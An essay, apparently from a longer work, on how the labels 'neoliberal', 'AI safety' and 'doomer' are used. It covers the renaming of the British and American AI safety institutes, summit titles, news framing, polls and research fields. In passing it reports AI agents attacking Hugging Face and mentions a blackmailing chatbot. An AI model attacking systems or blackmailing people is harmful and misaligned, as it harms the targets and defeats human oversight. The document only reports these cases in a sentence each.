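Boas and Gans-Morse classed an article's attitude as positive if, for example, it credited neoliberal reform with ending hyperinflation, and as negative if it blamed neoliberalism for poverty or used phrases such as "neoliberal crusaders." Articles that linked neoliberalism to something neither good nor bad, such as a shift in a country's party system, were neutral. Only four articles (3%) were positive, while 66 were negative, 66 were neutral (45% each), and 12 were mixed. More than a third of the sample came from one journal, *Third World Quarterly*.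 Without it, the negative share fell to 27% and the neutral share rose to 57%, but the positive share was still 3%. So most scholars outside that journal used the word without obvious hostility, but hardly any in the whole sample used it as praise. In a fifth of the articles, scholars prominently called other people neoliberals, but Boas and Gans-Morse found no contemporary author who called themselves one.

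The word referred to economic policies such as privatization in 72% of the articles, a whole model of development in 39%, an ideology in 22% and an academic school of thought in 14%. Some articles used it in more than one of these ways.

"Neoliberal" was once a compliment. Between the world wars, a group of German economists and lawyers now known as the Freiburg School wanted to rescue free markets by reforming them. They thought the state should break up monopolies and pursue social justice, and they called themselves neoliberals to show that they had moved on from nineteenth-century laissez-faire. In 1960 one of them, Alexander Rüstow, complained that old-fashioned liberals were taking the name. Chilean conservatives also used the word approvingly in the 1960s.

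Boas and Gans-Morse attribute the change to General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, which began in 1973. Economists trained at the University of Chicago rapidly privatized and deregulated the economy for him, and opposition scholars called these reforms neoliberal. One of those scholars, Oscar Muñoz, told Boas and Gans-Morse that he and the others had meant the word as blunt criticism. The government preferred to call its model a "social market economy," a phrase that also came from Germany and sounded kinder. In a Chilean journal from the 1980s, Boas and Gans-Morse found three round-table discussions in which only critics of the free market said "neoliberal."

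Critics of free markets say "neoliberal," while supporters say "orthodox," "liberal" or "neoclassical." Boas and Gans-Morse think this division explains why so few people define "neoliberal," and they call the result a "conceptual trash heap." People do argue about the definitions of democracy and fascism, because supporters of democracy don't want dictatorships to share the name and people who condemn fascism don't want to weaken the charge by applying it to every harsh government. But a critic of free markets who argued that some bad policy wasn't really neoliberal would seem to concede that markets do less harm than other critics claim.

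This is plausible, but they measured usage and only inferred the incentives behind it. They compared "neoliberalism" with "democracy" by citing other scholars' findings, without coding a second set of articles by the same method. Their history may also be too simple. In Dissent's *The Uses and Abuses of “Neoliberalism”*, the historian Daniel Rodgers finds that the word was invented several times, separately. One of those times was in 1983, when the American journalist Charles Peters used it for a more modest version of New Deal liberalism.

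Rodgers also thinks the word has too many meanings. He counts four (an economic system, a set of ideas, a bundle of policies and a culture) and notes that each already had its own name, such as "finance capitalism" for the first. He worries most that using a single name could discourage critics. They can dispute economic ideas in seminars and fight policies through politics, but they may despair of doing either if they think they face one enormous enemy.

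### What carries over to AI

Unlike "neoliberalism," "AI safety" is a label that many people use for their own work. They therefore have a reason to argue about what it covers, as they did in the 2023 dispute over a broad definition. In Boas and Gans-Morse's scheme, it is closer to "Marxism," a word that supporters and opponents both use, though they feel differently about it. Each side has a reason to specify what the word means, since the other might otherwise define it to suit itself.

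The Chilean government's choice of words is still a useful precedent for politicians who think a name has become a liability. They can stop using it and continue some of the same work under a name they prefer.

"Doomer" is more like "neoliberal" in that speakers mostly apply it to other people and seldom define it, and those people often prefer another name. Critics of doomers also gain little by arguing that someone isn't really one. But unlike "neoliberal," "doomer" was never a name that a school of researchers chose for itself, so it had no good reputation to lose, and a few people have adopted it even though it is an insult. These comparisons rest on examples, not on a count like Boas and Gans-Morse's. Testing them properly would require sampling articles that use each term and coding who applies it to whom.

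### "Safety" leaves the summit titles

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The word "safety" was dropped from the title after the first summit, while Joe Biden was still US president.

The agenda widened as the titles changed. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the first meeting would focus on misuse and loss of control, though its organizers said they did not intend to downplay wider risks to society. The French organizers added the future of work, culture and public-interest AI. This broader agenda gave a host a good reason to choose another title. The scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley was still called the International AI Safety Report.

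Vice President JD Vance was more hostile in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety," and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He also advised governments to be suspicious when large companies ask for safety regulation, since it may protect those companies from competition.

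Vance paired "safety" with a phrase for useless worry, so that people would respect the word less, without redefining it. This is close to Stevenson's quasi-definition. But he didn't come out against safety. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as adding that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window." *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (Mintz, 2025) summarizes his priorities as American leadership, light regulation, removing "ideological bias" from AI, and growth that benefits workers.

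### The British institute

Three days later, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's original remit was broad. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes its mission as being to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists the four kinds of risk it was to evaluate: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute* says its tests would cover risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Early in 2024, the institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

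In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change." This is hard to reconcile with what officials wrote in the same release, that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech." They listed its subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office.

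Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on." That isn't true of the remit officials published in 2023. It may be truer of how the staff spent their time, if bias had only ever been a small part of their work, but these documents don't give staff numbers or budgets for each subject. In a letter to a parliamentary committee the same day, Kyle wrote that other programs in his department dealt with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

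Kyle also kept the worry doomers are best known for, loss of control. In both texts he cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves, not only from malicious people using them. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, critics described a move "away from 'safety' towards 'national security'." They were right that the remit no longer included bias, but it still covered loss of control.

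Some of the institute's later research also went beyond crime and weapons. Summerfield and other staff helped write *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well chatbots could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Such research would have fitted easily under "societal impacts." By June 2026 the AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, described its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI," which would have suited its old name equally well.

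### The American institute

The change in the United States began with new research agreements that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the US AI Safety Institute, sent to the institute's outside partners, as Wired reported in March 2025. The earlier version listed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of partners, and encouraged work on the problem of models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth. The new version dropped all three terms and made "reducing ideological bias" a priority. It also left out tools for labeling AI-generated content and tracing its origin. The changes therefore affected the partners' tasks as well as the wording of the agreements.

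On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Albergotti described its earlier mandate as very broad. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick says the center's evaluations will "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The center would also look for foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems, and kept it in the same organization.

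"Demonstrable" works rather like "true" in Stevenson's example, because it suggests that the risks Lutnick left out can't be demonstrated. But researchers had demonstrated bias in commercial products many times, including in *Gender Shades*. In 2025 he had a better case for leaving out loss of control, but that case weakened after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Lutnick used "national security" to describe both a pretext and a goal. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," and then promising that the center would keep AI systems secure for the sake of national security. He gave no example of the censorship he meant.

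Much of the dangerous-capability testing survived. In November 2024, the old institute had set up a task force to test models for national security risks, including biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the renamed center similar evaluations to do. It also called for research on interpretability (seeing why a model gives an answer), control (keeping it under human direction) and robustness (making it reliable in unfamiliar conditions). Many people who do this research call it AI safety. The same plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks.

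The center's foreign-influence work was newer. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which tested, among other things, how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. The American institute's work therefore changed more with its renaming than the British institute's did. Officials in both countries kept testing for weapons and cyberattack risks and stopped working on bias as researchers had understood it, but the Americans also gave their institute the job of promoting the industry.

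### "Woke AI" and "super intelligence"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. By then, "woke" had changed from a term of praise to one of blame. In a 1938 recording, the blues singer Lead Belly advised Black travelers to "stay woke" in Alabama, where a court had sentenced young Black men to death on false charges of rape. Decades later, protesters used the word to mean alert to racial injustice, and by the early 2020s conservatives had made it a general term of contempt.

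The order does not define "woke." It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as the chief threat to both. It uses that label for practices ranging from falsifying facts about race or sex to including concepts such as unconscious bias. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Historians of any political view could object to those pictures. But accurately explaining what researchers mean by unconscious bias is different, and a company reading the order might not know whether a model that does so would meet the requirement.

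"Bias" is the clearest example of a persuasive definition in these documents, because it still sounds like something every engineer should remove, but its meaning has changed. AI ethics researchers had mainly used it to mean treating some groups worse than others. In the new research agreements and the order, it mainly means a political slant, especially a progressive one. Both meanings are legitimate, and a model can be biased in either sense or both. But an agency could now report that it had reduced bias without checking whether a hiring system treats Black and white applicants alike. The order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion an "existential threat" to reliable AI, using a phrase that many people associate with human extinction to describe a threat to the quality of a chatbot's answers.

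Albergotti's fear that disputes over diversity would harm work on bioweapons seems half right so far. The administration objected to the altered pictures and removed "safety" from the institute's name, but it kept the bioweapons tests.

The administration next called the subject "super intelligence." On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Three years earlier, officials would probably have called those measures AI safety.

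Nick Bostrom warned about "superintelligence" in 2014, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute collected signatures for a ban on developing it. By then, companies were using the word as a promise. Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and offered "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Bostrom and Meta largely agree on what the word means and differ mainly in their attitude toward it.

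### "Doomer" as an insult and a badge

People sometimes weaken an insult by using it about themselves. In 1906 a *Daily Mail* journalist coined "suffragette" to mock militant campaigners for women's votes. The militants accepted the name and in 1912 started a newspaper called *The Suffragette*. A few people have even reclaimed "neoliberal". In 2016, a dozen years after Boas and Gans-Morse's sample ends, members of London's Adam Smith Institute, which campaigns for free markets, began to call themselves neoliberals.

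The psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested the effect in ten experiments in *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (2013). People were more willing to use an insulting name for themselves when they thought of their group as powerful, and they felt more powerful after using it. Observers also saw them as more powerful and judged the word less harshly. "Doomer" refers to what someone believes, while the insults in those experiments, such as "queer," mostly referred to what people are. An observer may think better of the word "doomer" without finding the belief any more likely to be true.

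Krueger adopted the word in the title of *Diary of a Doomer*, and Liron Shapira named his interview program *Doom Debates* and calls himself a doomer on it. For both men the word has a fairly definite meaning, since they think AI may well kill everyone and say so in public. Because they want to alarm people, they wouldn't gain much from a milder name.

Adopting an insult can also separate people whom opponents had grouped together. "Suffragette" came to mean the militants, while peaceful campaigners kept calling themselves suffragists. If "doomer" came to mean only people who expect catastrophe and campaign against it, reporters would need other words for a bias auditor or someone living near a data center. That hasn't happened, because opponents have no reason to limit the word to people who accept it.

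In December 2025, MIT Technology Review used "AI doomers" in a headline about researchers who fear advanced AI, but noted that many of them would rather describe themselves as advocates of AI safety. One good reason to object to "doomer" is that it still suggests the resignation of the peak-oil and climate doomers, whereas someone who spends years trying to prevent a disaster must think it can be prevented.

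Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the *Big Technology* podcast in July 2025, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer." He was replying to the charge that he wanted to slow AI down. He explained that his father had died of an illness for which doctors found a much better treatment only a few years later, so he felt the harm of delay personally.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned against "doomerism," which he defined as believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way." This is a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense, because the word is still an insult but no longer applies to an executive who warns of catastrophe in a measured tone. The distinction is also real, since some people do treat AI as a prophecy and others argue from evidence. The first half of the definition doesn't apply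 to Krueger either, because he thinks governments can still prevent extinction, yet he uses the label for himself.

That September, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down together. This confirmed that he was a doomer to critics who apply the word to anyone who wants to slow AI down. By his own definition he still was not one, because he had called for action rather than despair. He and his critics could therefore agree on exactly what he believed about AI and still disagree about whether he was a doomer.

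## What the labels do to news coverage and public opinion

Reporters have to explain a debate with many positions in a few hundred words, under a headline of about ten. "Doomer" is useful to them because it is short and most readers can guess what it means. Once reporters have named one camp, they need an opposing one, so they quote an accelerationist and build the story around the disagreement.

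Writers who want to change the subject often present the debate as a contest too. *Big bang, low bar* quotes two examples from 2023. The editors of *Nature* asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." A week later, a *Washington Post* article about the "AI apocalypse" quoted critics who thought the warnings sounded "closer to a religion than research."

People disagree about AI in more ways than two camps can represent. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviews with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. It describes three debates: whether AI comes from rules that experts design or emerges from huge amounts of computing, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.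 Even if each debate had only two answers, people could combine them in eight ways. A news story about doomers and accelerationists covers only the third debate. Someone who thinks AI is merely a tool, and wants to slow it down because of what employers will do with it, is either labeled a doomer or left out.

### Who goes in which camp

Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reprints the introduction to a December 2025 MIT Technology Review article based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. The documentary *The AI Doc*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in March 2026. It follows Roher, who is about to become a father, as he asks prominent people whether AI will ruin his child's future. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who reviewed the film for Techdirt, sorted most of its interviewees into groups.

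| Group | MIT Technology Review's introduction | *The AI Doc*, as Weiss-Blatt sorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Doomers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Helen Toner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jeffrey Ladish | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Dan Hendrycks, Kokotajlo, Connor Leahy, Ladish, with Tristan Harris and Yuval Noah Harari as "populist voices" |
| Accelerationists or boosters | David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan | Peter Diamandis, Guillaume Verdon |
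| AI ethics | Nobody by name | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji, Karen Hao, David Evan Harris |
| Company heads | Sam Altman, for boasting about a new model | Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario and Daniela Amodei |

The magazine's article is fairer to the doomers than its headline suggests. It notes that many of them prefer another name, and it corrects the common belief that they all expect artificial general intelligence very soon. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, said that his case "isn't about imminence." Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the technology would matter enormously even if it were 30 years away. Most of the interviewees had moved their estimates of its arrival slightly later in the past year. A subheading describes Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner, as "not sure what's coming," which doesn't fit the label "doomer."

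The article covers AI ethics in three sentences, all in parentheses. It says that researchers in the field also favor regulation, but think people overstate the speed of progress and often regard artificial general intelligence as science fiction or a scam. This defines them by their view of general intelligence, which is the doomers' subject. An auditor with no opinion about it wouldn't fit any group the article describes. The article also mentions "immediate threats" without naming any, so a reader wouldn't learn that anyone had found bias in court software.

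A headline about "the doomers" also makes the whole group seem to share one mood. The subtitle of Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in *The Atlantic* in August 2025, described "the industry's apocalyptic voices" as becoming "more panicked." By December they were being described as "undeterred." Ladish, meanwhile, was relieved, telling *MIT Technology Review*, "Thank God we have more time." Wong's subtitle also placed the doomers inside the industry, while *MIT Technology Review* contrasted them with people from the industry who had gone to work in Washington.

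Weiss-Blatt accuses *The AI Doc* of false balance, or presenting two positions as equals when the evidence strongly favors one. She objects to seeing Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. That description doesn't help readers judge whether he is right. Weiss-Blatt doesn't place Li in any of her groups, perhaps because Li doesn't fit them.

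A better criticism is that the film presents Tristan Harris as standing between the doomers and the accelerationists, although the Future of Life Institute had given his organization $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk. Viewers would want to know about that funding when deciding how far to trust him as a neutral guide.

The film's cast includes five ethics critics, seven people in the doomer group and two boosters, but those numbers don't show how long each person speaks. Weiss-Blatt's review gives the ethics critics little attention. She lists all five but returns only to Hao, to dispute her warning that data centers could leave people without drinking water. She puts the error in Hao's book, which City Journal reported, at a factor of 4,500 instead of 1,000. The water warning has nothing to do with extinction, but Weiss-Blatt groups it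 with claims about a blackmailing chatbot and the regulation of sandwich shops as three falsehoods in a film that she says spreads "panic."

Neither the magazine's introduction nor Weiss-Blatt's list includes someone who lives near a data center, a novelist with a copyright claim or an engineer who tests robots. Different writers also label the same person differently. Techdirt counted Altman among the doomers in 2023, but Weiss-Blatt lists him with the chief executives.

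### What the coverage is about

Most reporting on AI's dangers isn't about doomers. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyzes 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. A program labeled every sentence that mentioned AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

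Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from before the launch and half from after. The first reader identified AI as the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the second did so in 31% and 67.5%. The share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for the first reader and from 16% to 30.5% for the second.

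With that increase, coverage became more alarming but not clearly vaguer. Ryazanov and colleagues think unexplained references to "AI risks" became more common, but mentions of specific threats, such as fraud and cheating in exams, also increased. Among the sentences that presented AI as the danger, the share with broad threats rose from 37% to 44% by one reader's count and fell from 52% to 45% by the other's.

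*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 12,385 articles that reported some harm from AI, published by 105 news sites in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model summarized the harms and sorted them into seven categories. It scored 0.90 against the researchers' hand coding of 300 harms, where 1 would be a perfect match.

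In the United States, 37.3% of the articles reported social, economic or environmental harms and 31.1% reported misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Discrimination or toxic content, misinformation, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" each appeared in about 20%. The last category covers both human extinction and chatbots that don't work properly, so fewer than a fifth of the articles can have been about extinction.

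Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets covered different stories under the same categories of harm. On system safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning ones wrote that AI might "annihilate humankind." On discrimination, left-leaning outlets described mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, while right-leaning ones complained of chatbots biased against conservatives and pictures showing the American founders as people of color. Discrimination appeared in 36.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles and 24.9% of left-leaning outlets' articles. Both sides could therefore agree that the press should cover AI bias and still want opposite stories. The contrasts in content come from examples that Allaham and colleagues chose, not from a count, and right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the American articles.

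A smaller Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), sorted 74 articles by subject. Ethics was the most common, with 16 articles, followed by regulation with 10 and risk with 9. Five articles were about the labor market.

These researchers all counted topics and dangers, so their figures can't show how often reporters wrote "doomer" or whom they meant by it. The figures do suggest that conflict between opposing camps is a small but conspicuous part of the coverage.

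### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

Many ethics critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first (3,000 people) and third (4,800) took place in the United States. The second split 3,000 people equally between the United States and Britain.

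The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

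The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, of which about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
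| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Only one figure in the other three rows is negative, though all of them should be if the distraction argument were right. That figure, a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051), and the larger third study showed a small change in the other direction. Britons took part only in the second study, so the third wasn't an exact repetition. Still, one nearly significant drop among six results is weak support for the distraction argument. In every group of the third study, including the one that had just read about extinction, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

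These experiments can't settle the whole argument, because someone filling in separate scales can worry more about everything at once, while an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Participants also read the headlines only once, while newspaper readers may see such stories for years.

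### One public worry or several

Americans have become more uneasy about AI. In June 2026, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

The public seems to tell the different dangers apart. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll from October in which 73% of those who answered saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 54% that it would increase economic inequality, and 33% that it would cause human extinction. The full text, carried by The Pulse of NH under the same title, adds that 66% opposed building new data centers in the country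 and 72% opposed one in their own community.

If 72% oppose a local data center and only 33% see a high risk of extinction, at least 39% of Americans must oppose the data center for reasons other than a high risk of extinction. Among Republicans, the figures are 58% and 24%, which leaves at least 34%. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a March poll in which opponents of local data centers mainly mentioned electricity costs, water and noise. A politician who attributes opposition to data centers to doomers' warnings is wrong about much of it.

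Readers can't tell from the same percentages how far the worries overlap. The 33% who see a high risk of extinction could all be among the 65% who see a high risk to jobs. But the two figures add up to only 98%, so it is also arithmetically possible that nobody holds both views. To show the overlap, pollsters would have to publish how the same people answered both questions.

The share of people who report fearing extinction from AI depends heavily on the question. Shortly before the ABC poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, more than twice ABC's 33%. However, Quinnipiac asked what AI "could potentially" do, and its total combines the 38% who were "very concerned," which is close to ABC's figure, with the 35% who were "somewhat concerned." Depending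 on the poll, a reporter could write that most Americans fear extinction or that most don't.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. In the same poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, close to the 55% in March despite a summer of hacking incidents and executives' warnings between the two polls.

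People's worries can go together without sharing a label. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used a Pew survey of 5,255 Americans to identify four groups of people who answered nine questions about AI in similar ways, ranging from an ambivalent group (10.6%) to an "Extreme Alarm" group (29.1%). People who worried more about AI also considered dangerous driving a more serious problem in their community, although politicians and reporters don't put speeding and drunk driving under the same label as AI.

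Rafe and colleagues think that general outlooks on the world explain the pattern. Distrust could have a similar effect, because someone who distrusts the authorities may expect them to mishandle jobs, power plants and superintelligence. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that the two-thirds who doubted that government policy would keep AI use appropriate were especially likely to expect job losses.

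Views of AI's risks also differ by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks very serious. In the ABC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% against 24%) and of greater inequality (66% against 36%). The two worries would therefore go together in the whole population even if they were unrelated within each party. This pattern could also have led to the label, if reporters noticed that the same people complained about several things and gave those complaints one name.

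Hoes and Gilardi provide some evidence that worries about existential and immediate risks are distinct. They used factor analysis, which checks which answers rise and fall together, and found that ratings of the two kinds of risk formed separate groups. People who rate one kind of risk higher may still tend to rate the other higher too.

### Testing the name itself

An experiment could show whether a label changes what people think, but correlations can't. No published experiment appears to have compared "AI safety," "AI security" and "AI risk" as names for the same policy, or tested how people respond when a reporter calls someone a doomer. Hoes and Gilardi varied the content of the stories but not the labels.

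*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closer because it studies wording, though only wording that makes AI sound human. Participants answered the same questions at the start and end, including how far testing an AI system can eliminate its flaws or prevent people from misusing it. Ryazanov and colleagues cite Inie (2024), which found that such language doesn't necessarily make people trust the technology more.

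Research on climate shows that a name alone can matter. In an experiment reported in 2011, Jonathan Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked some Americans whether "global warming" was happening and others whether "climate change" was. Among Republicans, 44% said global warming was happening and 60% said climate change was. The wording made no difference among Democrats (about 87% and 86%). Part of the effect may come from a difference in meaning, since a cold winter seems to count against warming but not against change. "AI safety" and "AI security" also differ in meaning, so it would be similarly hard to isolate the effect of the name.

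Researchers could measure the effect of the labels by showing everyone the same description of a policy, such as requiring an outside laboratory to test powerful models before release. Only the title would vary, between "AI safety bill," "AI security bill," "AI risk bill" and a plain bill number, so any difference in support would be due to the title. To test "doomer," they could give participants the same interview with a scientist under a headline calling her an "AI doomer," an "AI safety researcher" or a "computer scientist," then ask how far they trusted her and whether they accepted her argument.

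Bundling needs a more complicated test, because the question is whether one critic's embarrassment harms another. Participants would read about two critics of AI, one who predicts extinction and one who audits hiring software. Half would see both under the heading "AI doomers," and half would see each under a separate description. Within each half, some would then learn that the critic who predicts extinction had made a foolish forecast, and the rest would read something neutral. Everyone would then rate the auditor.

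Suppose the foolish forecast lowered trust in the auditor by 12 points when both critics appeared under the shared heading and by 4 points when they were described separately. The 4 points would come from hearing about one critic's mistake just before judging another, and the remaining 8 would be the effect of the label. Measuring that effect would take about four times as many participants as a simple comparison of two groups, because it is a difference between two differences.

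Researchers should also ask participants before the experiment whether they know the word "doomer." If most have never heard it, the word can't have affected public opinion much so far, however strongly participants react to it in the experiment.

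## How research fields accept, narrow or refuse the label

Researchers whose work others call "AI safety" can accept the broad name, narrow it, choose a new one, or insist they belong to a different field. Their choice affects which grants they can apply for, who reviews their papers and whether officials ask for their advice. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Thomas Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists argue over the boundaries of their profession and named these efforts boundary-work.

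Philosophers had long looked for a rule to separate science from everything else. Gieryn asked what scientists gain by drawing the line in a particular place. They may want to gain authority and jobs, deny both to people they consider pseudoscientists, or keep politicians from interfering in their research.

One of Gieryn's examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who gave popular lectures in London and competed for public respect with the clergy and with practical inventors. He stressed that science was useful and relied on experiment when he was arguing against the clergy, and that scientists looked for causes and valued knowledge for its own sake when he was arguing against the inventors. Both descriptions fitted Victorian physics, and each excluded one of his rivals. In a later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn looked at disputes from phrenology to cold fusion and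 found no stable criteria that could settle them all.

A field's boundary can benefit the people inside it and still be justified. Surgeons earn more because the law keeps untrained people out of operating rooms, but their patients benefit too. A reader who knows what researchers gain from a name therefore still has to check their reasons for it.

### Accepting the broad name

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case for accepting "AI safety" in its wide sense. Their definition, which they call the Safety Conception, includes in the field any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. They think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but don't follow it in practice. To explain this, they distinguish a manifest concept, which people believe guides their use of a word, from an operative concept, which actually does. The members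 of a club, for example, may sincerely say that anyone can join but never admit anybody under sixty.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini collect definitions as evidence of this gap. Wikipedia's article on AI safety begins with accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that the field is "particularly concerned with existential risks." A well-known research agenda from 2021 emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks." Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower idea the Catastrophic Conception. They also describe an Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and so leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. The quotations show that some prominent researchers use the name narrowly, but not how many do, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini selected them and didn't count how often each usage occurs.

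Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept would be best to have. They think a good one should explain what the field's central projects have in common and help reduce harm. On the first point, they observe that most technical safety research uses present-day systems and would apply to many kinds of harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. A definition limited to future catastrophes would separate these two problems even though they have the same cause.

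On the second point, the two philosophers imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, the second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the others would automatically reject some good projects. Research on catastrophe wouldn't necessarily lose funding in the first community, but it would have to compete on its merits, and they suspect it wouldn't do better than other projects.

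This comparison supports the broad name less than it seems to. The first community has a broad definition and also spends its money perfectly, but the definition doesn't cause the good spending. A real community could adopt the Safety Conception and still fund whatever was fashionable. A foundation could also compare projects from ten narrowly named fields and choose the best ones, so the case for funding research on merit doesn't depend on what the field is called.

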